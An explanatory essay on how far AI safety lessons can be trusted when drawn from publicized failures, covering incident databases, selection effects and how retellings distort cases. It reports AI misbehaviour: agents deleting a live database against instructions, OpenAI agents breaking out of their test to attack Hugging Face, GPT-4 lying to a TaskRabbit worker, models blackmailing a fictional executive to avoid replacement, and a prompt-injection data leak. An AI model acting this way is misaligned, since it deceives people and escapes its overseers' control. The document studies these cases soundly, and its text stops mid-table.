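# How Reliably AI Safety Lessons Can Be Drawn from Publicized Failures

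## What an AI incident is and what a lesson from one asserts

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused or contributed to harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of such events, gives three examples: a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm causes a market "flash crash", and a facial recognition system causes the arrest of an innocent person. Engineers read about incidents to avoid repeating them. Regulators, journalists and campaigners read about them too, and most draw a lesson, which is a claim about what the failure shows.

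Some lessons concern one product, while others concern AI safety as a whole and use a single public failure as evidence about far more dangerous systems. Whether such a lesson is credible depends on the event, who described it, and what the lesson asserts, which is often more than its author noticed.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalled that the people collecting cases in a spreadsheet in 2018 chose the word "incident" deliberately. They rejected "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because these excluded intentional harms, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" because they did not describe events, and "crashes" and "recalls" because they were too specific. "Incident" covered both scams and software faults, but it left open whether an event has to hurt anyone.

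A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. "Hazard" is a broader term for any circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose an industrial robot starts to move dangerously, but a worker nearby cuts its power and nobody is hurt. The three best-known public collections of AI incidents would classify this event differently because their definitions differ.

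The AIID counts the robot case as an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played a meaningful causal role. It uses the robot as an example of near harm, which requires that something independent of the system prevented the injury. If the robot had detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, the AIID's editors would usually not count the event, because a built-in safeguard would have worked as intended.

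The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would call the same event a hazard. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which sets out the OECD's definition, reserves "incident" for events that directly or indirectly lead to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms, and the category explicitly includes near misses. If the robot could plausibly have killed the worker, the event was a "serious AI hazard". The case where the robot stops itself is probably a hazard too, since the OECD's test is what could have followed, regardless of what prevented it.

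The third collection is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition, which covers publicly known sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises that caused or could have caused harm. The robot's behavior would be an incident under that wording, but only if it became public. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives a version that omits the words about potential harm, and there the answer might depend on whether a halted robot counts as a disruption.

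Whether a brief event on a factory floor counts as an AI incident can therefore depend on the definition, so anyone who quotes a count of incidents needs to know whose definition it uses.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as an AI incident because they disagree about what counts as harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which the AIID's editors were holding back until someone documented a misidentification. The paper proposes a separate category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. It also acknowledges another reading, in which the system's mere existence infringes rights to privacy and non-discrimination. The OECD's list of harms includes a clause on human rights that leaves room for that reading.

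### The public databases and the aviation analogy

The three collections gather their cases in different ways. Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, which opened to the public in November 2020. Human editors review the submissions and group all reports of one event under a single number. By May 2026 the archive held 6,173 reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor depends far more on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day groups those about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Each event takes the label that the models give to most of its articles, so an event with three articles is recorded as a hazard if two are classed as describing one. Human curators compile the AIAAIC Repository. According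 to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, it began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and grew into an open public-interest resource.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three. They screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor alone. News coverage heavily influences which events are recorded, and an event may not have happened as its entry describes. According to Atherton and McGregor, the AIID's governing principle is to record publicly documented allegations without adjudicating every factual claim. The OECD also says that it does not independently check the articles it collects.

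The idea behind such archives came from aviation. In the AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that air travel owes much of its increasing safety to a shared, systematic record of accidents and incidents, and that AI developers repeat one another's mistakes because they have no such record. The AIID was modeled on the database of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. In one of McGregor's examples, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children searches the archive, finds that YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and writes requirements to prevent a repeat. McGregor also expected the entries to help employees persuade colleagues that a risk needed attention.

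As evidence, McGregor cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. That fall reflects decades of better safety systems and training as well as record-keeping, so we cannot tell from it how much an archive achieves by itself.

The aviation analogy is also incomplete in a way that matters for drawing lessons. When the NTSB finishes an investigation, its report joins the case record, with findings on both the technology and the people involved. The AI databases adopted aviation's practice of archiving incidents without its investigations, and an AIID entry rests mostly on press articles. McGregor also noted that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while AI systems can be used anywhere.

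The word "incident" means different things in aviation and AI. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of one. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. An aviation incident is close to what the OECD calls an AI hazard, so comparing "incidents" across the two fields can easily mean comparing near misses with deaths.

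### Who gives the account, and what for

Most readers learn about an AI failure from one of four kinds of account. Each kind has a different purpose, which affects the questions the writer tries to answer.

A formal investigation is an inquiry with set powers, rules of evidence and a published method, meant to establish causes so that the event does not recur. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that Annex 13, the international rules for civil aviation investigations, also requires investigation of near misses and follows a no-blame principle. An AI failure tends to be formally investigated when the system is part of something that an existing body already investigates. For instance, the NTSB reported in 2017 on a collision between a truck and a car that was operating under automated control.

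The developer's own report draws on material that nobody else holds, such as logs, settings and the system's earlier behavior, so it is often the only source for what the system did step by step. But the report also has to reassure customers and hold up in a lawsuit. McGregor said in a 2026 talk that a company needs a catalog of its failures to improve its products, but that the same catalog can serve as evidence in a product liability case. Atherton and McGregor accordingly advise editors that an institution can be authoritative about what it did while protecting itself about responsibility.

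Journalists aim to tell the public what happened and who should be held responsible, usually soon after the event. They are independent of the company but may have seen only part of the record or depend on anonymous sources.

Advocates aim to change a practice or win redress. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the American Civil Liberties Union, which has documented more than a dozen wrongful arrests resulting from police reliance on facial recognition. Those cases may be enough to argue for restricting the technology. But they don't include the searches that ended without a wrongful arrest, and campaigners have little reason to find out how many there were.

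Any of these kinds of account can be accurate. Campaigners can have every fact right, and a company can be candid about its own fault. But a lesson often depends on a question that the account behind it was not written to answer.

### Four claims inside one lesson

A typical lesson contains four claims: what happened, why it happened, how often or where else it happens, and what would prevent it. An invented case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

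Suppose a small freight company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to clear out old test data overnight. By morning the customer database is gone. The founder posts online that the agent "ignored" an instruction to leave live data alone. A columnist reads the post and concludes that AI agents disobey orders and destroy data, so a human must approve every deletion. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar real case from July 2025, in which a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

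Establishing *what happened* at the freight company requires checking the log of commands, the account that issued them and the state of the backups. Suppose the log confirms that the agent deleted the database, but a backup restored everything except an hour of orders. The columnist's "destroy data" is then mostly wrong, but the claims about cause, frequency and remedy are unaffected. A mistake about what deleted the database would be more serious. If an old maintenance script running under the same account did it, there is no deletion by the agent to explain. The proposed remedy would still apply, because requiring human approval for every deletion would have stopped the script too.

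Establishing *why it happened* requires other evidence: the full text the agent had in front of it, the permissions it held, and ideally repeated runs with one condition changed. "Ignored" is a causal claim, because it implies that the agent had the instruction and acted against it. The founder may instead have given the instruction in a meeting and nobody passed it on, or the live and test databases may have had almost the same name. The agent deleted the database in either case, but the difference matters a great deal to AI safety. Confusing two names is an ordinary engineering fault, while an agent that knowingly overrides its user is an example of misalignment, in which a system pursues ends or uses means that it has reason to know its developers or users would reject.

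The freight company's files cannot show how often agents delete live data. For that, the columnist would need to know the exposure, meaning the number of sessions in which an agent with similar access could have done so. One deletion would produce the same headline whether it happened in five hundred sessions or five million. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw incident counts mix together people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use, so collecting more headlines does not fix the problem. For the same reason, Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from the 487 records in their registry. A single verified case can still refute the claim that agents never delete live data, which is useful but much less than the columnist claimed.

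*What would prevent it* is a claim about something that did not happen, and the best evidence for it is a trial of the safeguard with the people who would have to operate it. The columnist could be right about everything else and still be wrong about this, because an employee who approves sixty routine deletions a day may well approve the sixty-first without reading it. A remedy can also be sound even if the diagnosis behind it is mistaken. Taking away the agent's permission to delete live data would have saved the database whether the agent defied an instruction or misread a name.

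### Why frontier risk is the hard case

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, including systems that nobody has built yet. The OECD calls such an outcome an "AI disaster", meaning a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Many safety researchers worry that a highly capable system could escape its developer's control and cause harm on that scale. This has not happened, so the evidence has to come from smaller events.

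California's law on frontier AI already treats one kind of small event as a sign of a larger one. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that it defines. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The other requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

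Many of the smaller events are experiments. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstrated capability rather than realized harm, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The distinction affects a large part of their registry, where 285 records come from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations and only 5 of those involved actual harm. A demonstration can be excellent evidence that a failure is possible, but a lesson drawn from one misstates what happened if it omits that researchers set out to produce the failure.

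The founding analogy to aviation is weaker for frontier risk. Investigators of a near collision know from past collisions which kinds of error tend to come before one, but no frontier catastrophe has yet occurred that would show which lapses are precursors. A lesson therefore depends mostly on its claim about *where else* it applies, which must extend from a weaker system to a stronger one and from a lost database to an outcome without precedent. What the incident suggests about stronger systems depends on its cause. If the freight company's agent deleted the database because it confused two names, a more capable successor might make that mistake less often. But if it understood the prohibition and worked around it, a more capable successor might do so more effectively.

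## How failures come to public notice

The columnist in the freight company example learned of the deleted database because the founder posted about it. If the founder had quietly restored the backup, nobody outside the company would have drawn a lesson from the same failure. The failures that become public are an unusual group, which creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases people see have been filtered by something related to what they want to learn. For example, if reporters prefer dramatic failures, a reader who relies on the news will overestimate how dramatic AI failures usually are, even if every story is accurate.

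### From a failure to a public record

Before the public can learn from a failure, someone has to detect it, recognize it as an AI failure and record it. Then a journalist, researcher or database maintainer has to pick up the record. Mengesha and colleagues count six filters in all because they split this last step into three. The record must reach someone who reports it, a database's maintainers must find the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

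The losses multiply from one filter to the next. Suppose one kind of failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and another kind has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, but 1.6% of the second. The first kind would look about 34 times as common even if both happened equally often.

Slow and diffuse harms tend to go undetected. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, and the lender, who could compare thousands of them, has little reason to. No claimant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

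The same researchers also looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage them. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's monitor. Extrapolating from figures that OpenAI had published about its users, they roughly estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The two sets of numbers measure different things, since the database cases mostly involved a death or an injury, but the gap suggests how rarely a harmful reply becomes public unless physical harm follows.

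Other failures go unreported because the people who see them don't recognize them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected cases of apparent scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its user, from posts on the social network X, and warns that less technical users may not realize such behavior is worth mentioning. Experts can miss failures too. According to OpenAI's technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, an internal team noticed in May 2026 that agents were communicating in an unplanned way and breaking the rules by reaching the internet. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July responders took a compromised server offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the agents' messages, and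 the break-in followed within days.

After someone recognizes a failure, it still has to be recorded, and the organization that holds the record can usually keep it private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that when incident reports stay inside a developer, outsiders can neither analyze them nor hold the developer accountable. The law does little to change this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, by May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York (from 2027) had passed rules requiring companies to report AI incidents. Those reports go to the authorities, which have no duty to publish them.

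Even in aviation, much information about failures does not reach the public. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges accident data from many countries, cites a working paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization in which only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. The corpus also cites interviews with pilots operating in Greece, who gave fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers as reasons for not reporting incidents. Aviation has an international duty to investigate accidents, so we should expect a field without one to publish reports on an even smaller share of its failures.

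### What reaches the databases

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports. It concluded that the database is neither a complete nor a representative set of AI harms. The media prefer surprising or controversial events, only a very small fraction of the incidents they cover reach the database, and almost all of the reports are in English.

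A few people also do most of the collecting. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the database, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues about searching for more articles on an incident until new ones stopped adding anything or time ran out. Individual interests can therefore shape the record. Seven incidents in the database concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

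The database contains few accounts from the companies involved. In 2023 its editors began tagging public responses from developers and deployers, hoping to learn more about what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found these tags on 163 reports covering 48 of the 962 incidents, or about 5%, but 97% of these reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or a comment that a journalist had obtained from the company. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and in these the companies said they intended to learn but did not explain what they had learned.

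Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues took 1,901 AI incidents for which the company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, and checked whether those filings mentioned the type of risk involved. For half of the incidents, they never did. The filings mentioned the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

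Disclosure is improving by this measure. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a warning that chatbots may produce false information is much less useful than an account of a case in which one did, and companies seldom provide such accounts. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which appears in more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

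Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, show how a filter can change the apparent nature of a problem as well as its size. They coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Sexualized depiction was the main harm to the child in 316 cases, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. They warn against concluding from these counts that fake nude images are four times as big a problem for children as compulsive use of chatbots and feeds. A fake image circulating in a school is a distinct event that parents, police and reporters can point to, while dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and may never produce such an event. The study's sources were also mostly in English, and none of the 1,331 cases includes a child's own account.

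The public record of AI agent failures is biased partly toward whoever publishes most. One independent research site supplied the largest block of sources for *The Agent Incident Registry*, and vendors with mature disclosure programs are more visible in it. A careful company can therefore look worse than a secretive one. People also seldom report when a safeguard works, so the registry contains safeguard failures but not successes.

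These biases also change over time, which makes trends hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that growing public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual failures may attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It says the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the number of failures recorded in a database could stay flat while the actual number rises.

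### Why vivid cases seem typical

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works reasonably well for things we experience directly, because we usually remember common events more easily than rare ones. But it works badly when the examples come from the news, because strange or frightening events are more likely to be reported and are also easier to remember. Both effects lead us to overestimate how common such events are.

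In 2025, a weapons-detection system at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues, who use the case as an example, regard the system's error as ordinary and attribute the severity of the incident to the response, because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted. If the same system made the same error every week at another school, and a guard glanced at the screen and dismissed it, nobody would write about it. A reader who remembers the Baltimore case may therefore think that false alarms typically end in handcuffs, and may never consider the more mundane possibility that guards learn to ignore the system.

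Coverage can rise even as the danger falls. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites research which found that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, although such accidents became less frequent. Someone who judged the safety of flying by how prominently the news covered each crash could have missed the improvement.

Knowing about the availability heuristic helps less than one might hope, because memorable cases remain easy to recall. It is more useful to ask how many unremarkable cases would have to exist for a publicized failure to be unusual, and whether anyone would have reported them.

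### What one report says about frequency

Suppose a failure happens either once in 1,000 sessions or once in 10 million, and 5% of occurrences become public at either rate. If a newspaper then reports a case, how strong is that evidence for the higher rate?

The answer depends on the number of sessions. If there have been *N* sessions, the failure rate is *r* and a share *p* of failures becomes public, we should expect *N* × *r* × *p* public reports. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one report is very close to 1 − e^(−*Nrp*). The likelihood ratio is this chance under the higher failure rate divided by the chance under the lower rate. It is how many times more probable at least one report is if the higher rate is true than if the lower rate is.

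| Sessions so far | Expected reports at 1 in 1,000 | Expected reports at 1 in 10 million | Chance of at least one report at the higher rate | Chance of at least one report at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50,000 | 5 | almost 100% | 99.3% | about 1.007 |
| 1 million | 50 | 0.005 | almost 100% | 0.5% | about 200 |

After a billion sessions, a public report was almost certain under either rate, so a reader who sees one should be about as unsure as before. After a million sessions, the same report is about 200 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. A reader who had thought the lower rate 100 times as likely to be correct should now think the higher rate is about twice as likely.

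A popular product can reach a billion sessions quickly. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 850 million in December 2025, so even at one session per user per week, it would reach a billion in little more than a week. One report of a failure in such a product is therefore almost no evidence of how often that failure happens, but the same report could be alarming for a research prototype that has run only a few thousand times.

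The calculation uses only the fact that there was at least one report. The number of reports would be far more informative, since a billion sessions would be expected to produce 50,000 reports at the higher rate and 5 at the lower. If every case had a 5% chance of being reported, a reader who could find only a handful of reports could rule out the higher rate. In practice, the ten-thousandth case probably has a much lower chance of being reported than the first, because reporters lose interest in a failure they have already covered.

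The share of failures that is publicized may also depend on which failure rate is true, because a rare failure is more surprising and so more newsworthy. If half of all failures became public at the lower rate, but still only 5% at the higher one, the likelihood ratio after a million sessions would fall from 200 to about 20.

The absence of public reports is evidence against a failure rate only if that rate would probably have produced some reports. If 5% of failures become public, a million sessions without a report would be overwhelming evidence against the higher rate, which predicts 50 reports. But if only one failure in 100,000 becomes public, as might be true of a slow harm or a failure inside a company, even the higher rate would produce no reports 99% of the time, so their absence would be almost no evidence against it.

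### Companies choose what to disclose

Whether a failure becomes public depends partly on chance and partly on decisions by people with an interest in what lesson is drawn from it. The July 2026 break-in is the best-known recent case. Some commentators on AI safety argue that the public knows about the earlier failures inside OpenAI only because the agents attacked an outside company.

The order of events gives the argument considerable support. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first public account on July 16 and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21. The events of May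 became public in August, when two OpenAI employees described them at a security conference (Fortune, 2026). Some OpenAI staff had known about parts of the earlier activity for weeks.

One of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19, so the company might have discovered the break-in without Hugging Face's help and then published what it found, though nobody can check what it would have done. Developers sometimes open their records without an outside victim to force them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise that began months before the break-in, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organization that assesses risks from AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

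Even when outside reviewers judge independently, the company under review can limit what they examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, about 1,300 agent transcripts from the break-in, including the agents' raw reasoning, and METR praised this as an excellent precedent. But according to Forlini, OpenAI limited their review to the events of July 7 to 13, which excluded May and June.

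If agents at another developer had behaved the same way without reaching anyone outside the company, the public record would probably look the same. The lack of similar stories about other companies is therefore weak evidence that their systems are safer. Failures that a company contained are also the least likely to become public, so the public cases understate the number of internal failures and overstate the share that reach anyone outside.

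### Advocates choose what to demonstrate

Organizations that want people to take AI risk seriously also choose which results to publicize. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behavior and briefs policymakers about it, has been unusually open about how it chooses. In a public exchange, a critic suggested that Palisade's method amounted to changing an experiment until the result looked scary and then publishing it. A staff member replied that this was close but importantly different, because the group publishes what it finds interesting or surprising and would publish a result that undercut its own case.

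The staff member thought choosing what to investigate was at least as important as choosing what to publish. Palisade looks for behavior that current models can show, that matches a step in its argument about how AI could take over, and that will affect non-experts emotionally without misleading them. The critic pointed out that nearly everything on the group's website from before 2025 seemed to be a scary story with little connection to that argument. The staff member largely agreed, and explained that Palisade had started partly to produce scary demonstrations and had since changed its focus.

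The staff member said that most of the research was unlikely to change Palisade's own views. For example, if the group found that models in 2026 could not copy themselves effectively, it would expect them to manage it in a later year. Such a demonstration can be honest, and even important, but its purpose is to show other people something the researchers already expect, not to run a test that their theory could easily fail.

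Researchers can get striking results through selective searching without being dishonest. Suppose they try 20 independent experimental set-ups, each with a 5% chance of producing alarming behavior through some quirk of the design. The chance that at least one will is 64%. A company that ran 20 safety tests and published only the ones its model passed would mislead in the other direction, even though the results it published were accurate. In both cases, readers need to know how many attempts there were, what happened in the unpublished ones, and who decided when to stop.

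An account is not false just because a company or an advocate has an interest in it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and readers can check each one on its merits. But METR selected the cases for that behavior, so readers cannot infer from the number of cases what share of all agents behave this way, whatever METR's motives.

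### What a selected case can still prove

A selected case can still prove that something is possible, an argument mathematicians call an existence proof. The freight company's one deleted database would refute the claim that agents never delete live data, whether the example came from a random sample, a lawsuit or a researcher who spent six months looking for it.

The reply is correct, and it explains why campaigners and safety researchers reasonably value demonstrations. Palisade's staff member described watching skeptics drop the objection that AI models cannot be creative once they saw one solve a cipher. For such skeptics, a single example settles a question that abstract argument had not settled, but an expert who already accepted the possibility learns much less from it.

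An existence proof shows only that something can happen under the conditions in which it happened. OpenAI emphasizes in its report that the models in the July break-in were running without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The case therefore proves that such agents can break into another company's systems during an internal test with those safeguards off, but not that they could do so from inside a public product.

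A small change of wording is often enough to turn a claim that a failure is possible into an unsupported claim about how often it happens. "An AI agent has deceived its user" reports an event, but "AI agents deceive their users" sounds like a description of what they normally do. One verified case is enough to support the first claim, but the second requires knowing what share of interactions involve deception. Companies make the reverse mistake when they call a failure "isolated", which is also a claim about frequency and needs the same evidence.

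For some decisions, knowing that a failure can happen is nearly enough. Even at the lower of the two rates in the worked example, a service with a billion sessions would have had about 100 failures. If each could empty a customer's bank account, the operator would have good reason to act on the first verified case without waiting to learn which rate was true. The operator could sensibly wait for better data if each failure only produced a rude reply.

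## Tracing a story back to its first record

Most people learn about a public failure from a retelling, meaning a later account by someone who did not examine the original evidence. Each writer tends to rely on the one before, so an early mistake can spread to every later version. Anyone who wants to check a lesson can trace the story backwards in four steps:

1. Find the earliest document that describes the event.
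2. Note what its author saw directly and what the author heard from someone else.
3. List what each later version added or left out.
4. Ask whether the lesson still follows from the earliest document.

The second step matters because the earliest public account may be second-hand. The freight company's founder, for instance, posted about the deletion before the columnist wrote about it, but had seen only the result. The first record of the deletion is the command log.

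### The neural network that learned the weather

For decades, lecturers have told a story about the US Army training a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network works perfectly until someone tries it on new photographs. Then somebody notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The usual lesson is that a system can pass its tests by relying on an accidental pattern in its training data.

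In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions of the story and found that they contradict one another on almost every detail. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and they appear in sunshine or under cloud. In one version, the mistake comes from the way the film was developed. The researchers discover the mistake within hours or during a disastrous demonstration to the military. None of the versions leads back to an original study.

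jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, quotes a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus that introduced the story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus also told it in a book that year, in nearly the same words but without calling it a legend.

The tank story most likely originated in a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a talk in Los Angeles. In a 2013 email, he recalled that the speaker, about half a century earlier, had shown how a network could learn to detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not mention in the email whether anyone had checked this.

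Gwern thinks the talk probably concerned a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank detector for the Army in the early 1960s. Their 1964 paper reports no such failure, and their method removed differences in overall brightness between images. Kanal later wrote that the detector worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have left little public evidence to contradict a rumor. Gwern inferred the link between Fredkin's question and this project. A failure in some other secret project remains possible, though nobody has produced a record of one.

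The legend has nonetheless entered the AI Incident Database, which files Gwern's own article as *Report 422* under an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The Society's write-up, which Willison (2023) quoted on June 1, described "one simulated test" in which a drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. According to the write-up, the drone had learned in training to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator in the simulation.

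The write-up recorded the speech first-hand, but its account of the test was second-hand. The Air Force denied that evening that the test had taken place, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*. The next day the Society published a retraction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduced. In it, Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke", called the simulation a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and said the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, "real or simulated".

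Even if the Air Force pressed Hamilton to retract, there would still be no test record to draw a lesson from, only a speech he had withdrawn.

The correction did not fully replace the story. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a corrected headline, but its web address still gives the original version. The headline of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* continues "AI drone attacks operator to achieve mission" and doesn't even mention a simulation.

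### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4, released in March 2023, described an exchange between the model and a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Futurism called this a terrifying example of an algorithm "being able to escape human control".

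ARC Evals, the team that ran the test and later became METR, published a transcript. The testers had told the model to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. The team had not yet built a browsing tool for the model, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed and described the results in text.

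The worker opened the account, but the model faced another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed handing the problem to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that idea with a hint to ask the worker again, and the model told the lie in the conversation that followed. The lie didn't get the model logged in, because the last CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the worker's answer.

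The model came up with the lie itself, reasoning before it replied that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Futurism attributed the first part of that reasoning to the model's prompt, which made the model look less responsible than the transcript does. ARC Evals withheld its exact prompts, so outsiders cannot rule out that something in them encouraged secrecy. The false name already encouraged the model to pose as a person.

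Other versions of the story left out the human help the model received. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes an account in which the model "was able to hire a human" and then lied about it, and raises the question of how a program that cannot handle a CAPTCHA managed to pay anyone. ARC Evals had deliberately allowed the help in order to explore abilities just beyond those of current models.

The transcript therefore supports the lesson that GPT-4 would sometimes deceive a person to finish a task, but not that it could get past such barriers alone. We can also learn little from it about what today's agents can do, since they operate browsers without a researcher at the keyboard.

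### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, described tests in which a model managed email at a fictional company. The model read that an executive planned to replace it later that day and was having an affair. Nobody told it to blackmail him, but the researchers wrote the emails so that honest alternatives seemed hopeless. Colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive and the board were out of reach.

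Anthropic tested 16 models in this scenario, with 100 samples per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of samples, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none until the researchers added to the prompt. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goals, no model misbehaved.

The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that blackmail appeared "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96% was a share of runs of one scenario, which the researchers had designed to encourage blackmail. The newspaper's readers would think that almost any situation could provoke it.

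People also repeat the result as "an AI blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down", as if it had happened at a real company. Anthropic had said that no real people were involved and that it knew of no such behavior in actual use. A report can keep that context in a few words. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), for example, referred to a "fictional version" of Anthropic's chief executive when it described a later experiment in which Claude helped an employee challenge an apparent cover-up.

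An incident closer to the retold version has since happened. Anthropic (2026) cites an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, after he rejected its code. Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The incident is evidence of coercion outside a laboratory, but the 96% figure does not measure how often it happens there.

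### Changes that recur

Most of the errors in these retellings come from the same few changes. Each change makes a story shorter and more striking, so a writer can introduce it without meaning to mislead.

| Change | Where it happened | What to look for in the first record |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical becomes an event | Tank and drone stories | A date, a place and a witness |
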